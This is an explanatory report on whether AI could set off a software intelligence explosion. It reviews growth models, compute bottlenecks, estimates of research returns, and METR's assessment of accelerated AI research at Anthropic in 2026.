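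Even a perfect estimate for human research might not carry over to AI. Thousands of copies of one model might duplicate more effort than thousands of people because they would tend to have the same ideas, or less because they could read one another's notes within seconds. Either effect would change λ, and therefore r. r must also fall to zero as software approaches the limits of what any program could do on the available chips. Eth and Davidson infer that an explosion is more likely if AI takes over research soon, while there is plenty of room for improvement.

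*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that experts still disagree so much because all the empirical work so far has relied on flawed data and models. Newer data have not settled the matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the equivalent of r at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

### Progress in rounds

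Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, so each small gain in efficiency immediately starts contributing to the next. Ord argues that in AI development this contribution is delayed, because a better training method doesn't make the AIs doing the research more capable until somebody has used it to train a new model. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time, by analogy with the time between generations in a growing population.

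For example, suppose efficiency A starts at 1 and grows by A² per round, which corresponds to p = 2. If growth is continuous, A reaches infinity in the time one round takes. If each gain becomes usable only at the end of a round, A is 2 after the first round, then 6, 42, 1,806, and about 3.3 million after the fifth. With six-month rounds, efficiency would rise about 3.3-million-fold in two and a half years, but it would still be finite on every date, however steeply the gains grew.

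Ord warns against confusing the generation time with the doubling time, because only a shrinking generation time can produce singular growth. In the fifth round of this example, efficiency doubles nearly eleven times, or once every 17 days on average. The doubling time is heading towards zero, but each new model still takes six months to arrive.

The time each round takes also has to shrink fast enough. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the lengths of an endless series of rounds add up to a finite total and capability eventually passes every level. If only a finite number of rounds fit in before some date, and each adds a finite amount, capability is still finite on that date. If infinitely many rounds fit in and capability has no ceiling, it will have passed every level by then.

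A process must meet both conditions to be singular, however well it does on one of them. If its rounds never get shorter than a week, it will never be singular, even if each round multiplies capability a billionfold. Adding the same small amount each round is enough, though, if the rounds shrink fast enough.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a process that meets both conditions. He imagined AI doing the work behind Moore's law, the tendency of computers to double in speed every couple of years. The AI researchers would run on the computers they were improving, so each doubling of speed would halve the time they needed for the next. After a first doubling of 2 years, the next ones would take 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 4 years, so computing speed would become infinite at that point.

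Rounds can also shrink towards zero without this happening. Suppose the nth round takes 2/n years, so that the first four last 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months. The first million rounds would take about 29 years, and the total would keep rising without limit. If the nth round took 2/n² years, all the rounds together would take about 3.3 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same contrast when he developed Solomonoff's model. Singular growth occurred when computing speed rose with the square, but not when it rose linearly.

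Solomonoff's series leaves out most of the practical difficulties. Sustaining Moore's law has taken ever more researchers and capital, factories take time to build, and physics limits how fast a chip can be. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any version of the loop could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software around it, such as its tools and instructions. But that software is a tiny part of what makes an AI better at research, and the gains would probably soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better method for the main training run takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades.

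Eth and Davidson had expected training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. If research made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a threefold gain to cut a two-month run to about 20 days, and the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger system. Ord agrees that repeating this would shorten the rounds for a while, but he expects their length to stop falling eventually.

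Ord therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential, but not singular, as the default. Such growth can't occur in Jones's equation, because every p above 1 leads to infinity on a finite date. Ord shows that some other continuous equations allow it, but only within a narrow range. If progress instead comes in rounds that can't become arbitrarily short, it occurs whenever the gain per round grows more than proportionally with A.

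If each round instead improves A by a fixed percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible, the acceleration would be temporary. Growth would speed up while AI was shortening the rounds. Once the rounds reached their minimum length, growth would continue at a constant and much higher exponential rate, until the software approached some limit and progress levelled off.

In the worked example with r = 2, the tenth doubling takes about four weeks and the twentieth would take three and a half days, but training a leading model from scratch can take several months. Unless developers could greatly shorten training or do without it, the AI researchers at work during the later doublings would be older, less efficient models than the equation assumes, and those doublings would take longer than the example predicts.

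Accelerating growth alone is therefore not evidence that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month and 20% in the next, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would never become infinite. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

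None of this makes the process slow enough to be safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

### More labour or more intelligence?

Because A measures efficiency, these models describe a growing supply of AI labour of a fixed quality. A company might go from running ten thousand AI researchers on its chips to running ten million, but none of them could solve a problem that was too hard for the first ten thousand. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do some of both.

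Eth and Davidson try to cover progress in both efficiency and capability. They count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's research output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This extends the definition of r, but the historical estimates are still almost entirely about efficiency. Eth and Davidson believe that new capabilities have mattered much more than efficiency, so their figures may leave out the more important kind of progress.

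Treating research as a single quantity of labour also implies that enough weak researchers can replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli rejects this assumption and adds a separate condition on how quickly AI learns research tasks that only people could do before.

A model of rising intelligence would need a scale for intelligence, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Even ranking every AI from least to most intelligent wouldn't show how far apart they are. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly when measured by rating points, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because ratings are logarithmic. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can therefore depend on the choice of scale. Singular growth is less sensitive to that choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm.

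Even if AI research speeds itself up, AI's other abilities may not improve with it. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proving a theorem or writing a program that passes its tests. Even with unlimited efficiency, AI might master all of these tasks and still be worse than people at work where there is no clear way to score the result.

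## What could slow the feedback loop?

In Jones's equation, progress depends only on AI labour once AI does all the research, so a developer that doubles its AI workforce always speeds up. Real laboratories need other inputs too, and Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers. A shortage of any one could limit how much the others contribute.

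Suppose a laboratory tests each new training method by training a small model, and its chips can run ten tests a week. If AI raises the supply of ideas from ten a week to a thousand, the laboratory can still run only ten tests. Testing the ten most promising ideas helps, but progress won't be a hundred times as fast. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one adds little without more of the other, and substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other.

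### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm that minimizes costs changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers' wages double and the price of compute stays the same, a firm with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 0.5 it will use about 1.4 times as much, and with σ = 0 it won't change the ratio.

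The same number determines how much extra labour can achieve on a fixed stock of chips. In the standard formula, with equal weight on compute K and labour L, the speed of progress is:

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour grows and compute doesn't. The formula is undefined at σ = 0 and σ = 1, so the table uses the limiting values there.

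| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

Below σ = 1, progress has a maximum speed, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how well they work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show how the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the returns to software research, r, must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour's contribution counts only in proportion to its share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts compute's share at about two thirds. That leaves about one third for labour, so r would have to exceed 3, and most published estimates are lower.

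If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of human researchers would then make faster and faster progress without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Evidence from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that is right, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

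Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because a convincing test of a new method may have to grow with the leading models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

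The two results differ because training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run uses four times as much compute, an experiment the size of that run costs twice as much as before. The companies were spending a growing share of their money on compute, which means they were replacing labour with compute if they were responding to cheaper chips, but evidently needed the large experiments if they were paying more and more for each one.

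The data can't settle which version is right. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the second estimate is an attempt to measure the effect of an input that doesn't vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

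The first estimate has better data behind it, but if it were correct, allowing for training compute shouldn't have changed the answer. Calculating the price of compute differently also lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. Even if 0.89 were exact, the formula above would put the ceiling at more than 300 times the starting speed, so the limit might not matter until very late.

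### Could better researchers need fewer experiments?

Economists have estimated σ for other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI research to about six times its current speed. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates are a poor guide. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them more capable. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times.

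A laboratory with abundant labour could plan each experiment more carefully, choose among many more ideas, stop failing runs early and test methods on smaller models. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training efficiency doubles, a laboratory that can't get more chips can still run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

This reply is weaker if experiments have to keep pace with the frontier. When efficiency doubles, the largest training runs improve as much as the experiments do, so the laboratory can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. If researchers learned to draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of the size, they could do a thousand times as many, but the number would then be fixed again. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain like this doesn't change whether an explosion can happen. To change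 that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

Davidson answers that near-frontier experiments can't have been essential in the past. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against a milder shortage, because the number of researchers was also rising steeply and may have made up for it.

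The history of individual methods supports the sceptics. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues, whose figures Tadepalli uses, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold came from changes that help equally at every scale. A laboratory that tested methods only on tiny models might have rejected the most valuable ones, although it might also have noticed that their advantage grew with model size.

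Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and doubts that the limit is below thirtyfold. He therefore expects σ to lie between about 0.83 and 1. In the LessWrong discussion of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, he accepted another argument for this view, that the ratio of labour to compute had changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. He found it less persuasive against the version of the bottleneck argument based on near-frontier experiments.

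Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year on existing hardware. His range for σ rests on judgements about the maximum speed, which nobody has been able to test.

### Tasks that resist automation

The same logic applies to the tasks that make up research. If AI writes code and runs experiments almost instantly but a person must still choose what to study, that choice soon takes up most of the time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls such tasks weak links and argues that growth won't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

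Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what this means for the whole economy. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of output, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The calculation assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would add only about 1% to output. Making cognitive work infinitely productive would add less than 20%, if that work makes up a third of the economy. But the result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.75, the same change in cognitive work would more than triple output.

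Jones and Tonetti then let automation produce ideas that lead to further automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of American business since 1950, annual growth rises only from 2% to about 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always require people. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to roughly 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

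In the slower scenario, the paths with and without this permanent limit look the same for about 75 years, so today's growth figures can't show whether some tasks will always need people. The history behind the scenarios is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks each industry had automated and when. Both scenarios extrapolate from earlier machines, so they are a poor guide to the effects of an AI that learned most cognitive work within a few years.

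Another possible limit is that insights have to come in order. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) compares research to a computing job divided among many processors. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the job has to run in sequence, unlimited processors can make it at most ten times as fast. In Liang's model, people must make every novel decision, meaning one that the AI can't predict from what it already knows. In simulations where 30% of decisions were novel, a more capable AI cut human effort by more than half, but doubling a task's length still doubled the human effort.

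Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The model excludes AI that sets its own goals, and Liang thinks AI that learns during a task is the most likely reason the framework would fail. The model therefore describes research in which people supply the new ideas, and it is not evidence that AI couldn't supply them.

Even for AIs, insights might have to come one after another, which would limit how much a larger workforce could speed up research. If a project needs 20 insights, each building on the last and taking a week of thought, a million copies of the same AI might take 20 weeks, just as one would. An AI that thought ten times as fast would need only two weeks. The limit therefore matters much less if AI researchers also become faster or more capable.

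### Two conditions for an explosion

A task that only people can do is less of an obstacle if AI will soon learn it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes a recent growth model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Tadepalli works out how fast automation would have to spread in AI research for a laboratory with a fixed number of people and chips.

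His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Improvement at a task AI can already do counts as a gain in efficiency. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1.

To sustain the feedback loop, AI has to become both more efficient and able to do more tasks. If AI can do only a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers could produce alone. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. Teaching the AI new tasks raises this limit but doesn't add labour. If the chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers, that work is just spread over more tasks.

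Suppose a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With λ and β as in Jones's equation, the two returns are:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The first is r for the efficiency of running AI. The second is the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires both to exceed 1, and the lower one determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run.

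| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Tadepalli combined four measures of efficiency, giving half the weight to the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. He estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown almost as fast, about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns are only just above 1. They would be about 1.4 using the price measure alone, and about 0.1 using the lowest of the four measures, which counts only improvements that help at every scale.

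For capability, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's data, the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli used the times people took on METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and counted only that share, because an explosion has to happen without additional compute.

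He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely constraint. Returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80% of simulations. In 37%, capability met its condition and efficiency did not, while the reverse happened in 7%. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

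The capability figure is based on little data. Only 15 of the test tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5, so the model relies on a guess about how much AI research consists of longer projects. Its value of σ comes from a model of the wider economy because nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. The test tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. If AI learns messier work more slowly, the true capability returns are lower than this figure.

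Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that laboratories need for training and experiments. If near-frontier experiments were essential and their number fixed, an explosion would be impossible however high both returns were. Other simplifications could make an explosion look less likely than it is. In the model, an AI with better research judgement than any person is only a more efficient worker, and people always keep some tasks. If AI took over every task, only the efficiency condition would remain. Because 56% of the simulations meet that condition, full automation would change the overall result only slightly.

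### Delays and hard limits

Long training runs would delay a takeoff but not stop it. Even if the generation time reaches a minimum, as Ord expects, each new model could still be far better than the last. A shortage of chips or electricity would also delay it. If training compute stopped growing and software kept contributing at the rate Tadepalli assumes, time horizons would double about every 285 days instead of every 131. The slowdown would probably be larger, since growing compute has also helped researchers find better algorithms. More chips would speed up progress without necessarily making it self-sustaining. *More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms* points out that exponential growth in chips can't by itself make progress faster than exponential.

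A bottleneck can stop the acceleration if the scarce input can't grow and developers can't learn to do without it. A small set of research tasks that AI could never do would eventually stop the acceleration, while tasks that AI learns late would only delay it. The acceleration would also stop if efficiency returns stayed below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas would grow faster than the AI workforce.

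If progress requires experiments and their supply is fixed, a software intelligence explosion could not happen. Takeoff could still continue as developers bought more chips and ran more experiments, and it might not be slow. If the ceiling on research speed were 30 times today's pace, a laboratory near it could make ten years of progress at today's pace in four months, provided ideas did not become much harder to find.

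## Has AI already begun to accelerate AI research?

AI can make research faster without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 10 points a year on some scale, and AI assistants raise the pace to 20. Each new model helps the researchers a little more than the last, but if that extra help only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the pace stays at 20. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would keep rising, perhaps to 25 and then 35, even if the laboratory added no chips or staff. By November 2026 there was good evidence of a speed-up at one leading company, Anthropic, but only rough calculations about whether AI research was accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

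### How strong is the loop?

In the standard model, better software makes it possible to run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for it to make each AI researcher more capable. They split the feedback loop into two links. Better algorithms make the next model more capable, and a more capable model helps find better algorithms.

They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 0.6. One weak link, caused for example by a shortage of chips for experiments, can therefore make the whole loop weak.

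The growing difficulty of ideas enters as a second term. With β as in Jones's equation, progress accelerates on fixed inputs if:

(1 − β) + strength of the loop > 1

With a strength of 0.6, the total is 1.1 if β is 0.5, so progress accelerates, but only 0.9 if β is 0.7, so progress slows down. This generalizes the threshold r = 1.

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues restate it as a requirement that the product of three numbers exceed 1. The first is r, measured as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The third number is how much capability rises with efficiency. Models gain about 4.5 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index each time training compute doubles, and the calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency produces the same gain.

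There is almost no direct evidence about how much more research a laboratory gets done when its models become more capable. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate the minimum effect needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, which is a 15% rise in research productivity for each additional point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive. A 15% gain per point compounds to nearly a doubling over 4.5 points, which is roughly the increase in research that the next doubling of efficiency requires when r is 1.

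They then estimate the productivity gain. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

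That is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it appears to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4% a point. But 9% is an average over more than a year. If most of the benefit came with the last few points, the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

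The threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from about threefold to tenfold a year, depending partly on how much of the development process they cover. With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort were growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23%. So we can't use the calculation to determine whether AI research is above or below the threshold, though it does identify the quantity that matters most.

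It also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With training compute fixed at 100 units, capability could never exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms became. Beyond that limit, AI systems would produce methods that nobody had enough chips to use.

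More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and the chips make the next models more capable still. This funding loop could accelerate a company's progress even if its software loop fell short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues left the funding loop out of their estimate, partly because they expect it to be slower.

### Growth spurts and narrow gains

Meeting the condition once doesn't guarantee meeting it later. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of model development than others, which could produce a temporary growth spurt.

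Suppose building a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Another tenfold improvement brings the total to 50.5, a gain of only 9%. Progress would look rapid at first and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

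Some parts also have little room to improve. If the low-level programs that do a network's arithmetic already use half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double their efficiency. Spurts seem most likely where researchers can check results quickly, as when they try to reduce the cost of running a finished model. A new network design takes much longer to test.

A laboratory might also speed up progress in only some abilities. The feedback loop needs only those useful for AI research, so they could improve faster and faster while progress in most other work continued at its old pace. This would produce the uneven abilities that Ord describes, with AI ahead of people on tasks a computer can score and behind them on others.

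Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they don't assume it would stay narrow. An AI built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn on the job from a few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere. Until then, progress could accelerate dramatically on the tests that are easiest to score, while most employers hardly notice a change.

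### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence of an actual speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 key employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive to share.

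METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, though they still disagreed about parts of the evidence.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and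 some models left out, and that almost every version showed scores rising about twice as fast as before.

Three of the models in the data were unreleased. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and its pace otherwise didn't change. The three unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

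METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, so something else must have changed a great deal. Suppose algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, in line with the industry-wide estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Effective compute would then have grown 13.5-fold a year. Doubling that growth rate would mean about 180-fold growth a year, and if training compute still grew only 4.5-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 40-fold a year instead of threefold.

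Anthropic has not published its true figures, which may be quite different. Still, the example suggests that either Anthropic's software has been improving extraordinarily fast or its scores now rise partly for other reasons, such as training aimed at the kinds of task the index measures. METR says its estimate might be too high, in part because the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers.

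The index may also miss some progress. 80,000 Hours notes that the rise in AI's scores on mathematics tests had not sped up much, even though AI was by then helping to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. If so, an average over the whole year would understate the current pace.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

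METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI but considers that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. 80,000 Hours says a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them would explain why it has lasted.

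Scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which is consistent with AI having caused the speedup. But this is weak evidence, because a better training method could have produced both Claude's improved coding and the higher scores. In an interview, one researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. Staff said that most of the benefit came from this kind of assistance rather than from AI working entirely on its own.

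Employees' estimates are far higher than METR's. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express describes this as double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these estimates are accurate and the two models were less than five points apart on Epoch's index, a doubling of research productivity between them would exceed the 15% threshold.

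METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. A programmer who finishes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a staff survey that Anthropic's February risk report cited as evidence about automated research. METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it nearly useless for judging the overall risk.

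Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine.

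METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its independence makes its judgement more credible than a company's own claim. But METR says that the public has to rely on that judgement more than is ideal, and that even people who saw the redacted evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

### The case for a smaller speed-up

Toby Ord argues that the scores support a lower figure. According to 80,000 Hours, he points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding about compute, because compute could grow at the same average rate as before and still reach the models in uneven steps. One large step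 during the year would make the line look steeper.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR did not rely mainly on the scores, which are the part of the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. That is a fair defence of METR's reasoning, but it requires readers to give weight to evidence they haven't seen. Ord's figure falls just below the confidence interval for the scores and inside METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3. A cautious reader of the public evidence could accept his figure and still conclude that Anthropic has sped up.

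Comparison with other companies gives more support to the sceptics. Epoch's public index was still on trend in September 2026 and shows no sign of a doubling. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when METR measures it against rivals' models instead of Anthropic's own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

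If Anthropic was catching up, some of its gains came from matching what others had already shown to be possible, and those gains are weak evidence of how quickly AI can advance the frontier. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he checked it against public data, but he said the check convinced him.

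The public index excludes unreleased models, so it could fail to reflect any recent acceleration inside the laboratories yet. But METR examined only one company, so its findings can't show whether the whole field has sped up.

### Has Anthropic passed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", at which the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

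In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe it had reached this point, because progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data, so the public statement was true by a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In September, according to thezvi, the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models.

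These figures are close, but METR's doubling and Anthropic's threshold measure different things. METR compares the current pace of progress with the pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained pace before AI was much help. If progress was unusually slow during METR's period, the pace could double without meeting the policy's threshold. METR's finding also covers well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to capabilities overall.

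The answer also depends on how strictly one reads the second condition. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. If the condition requires AI by itself to double the pace, Anthropic would have just missed the threshold. Cotra describes the policy as requiring only that AI be a plausible explanation for the doubling, and on that reading she concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold.

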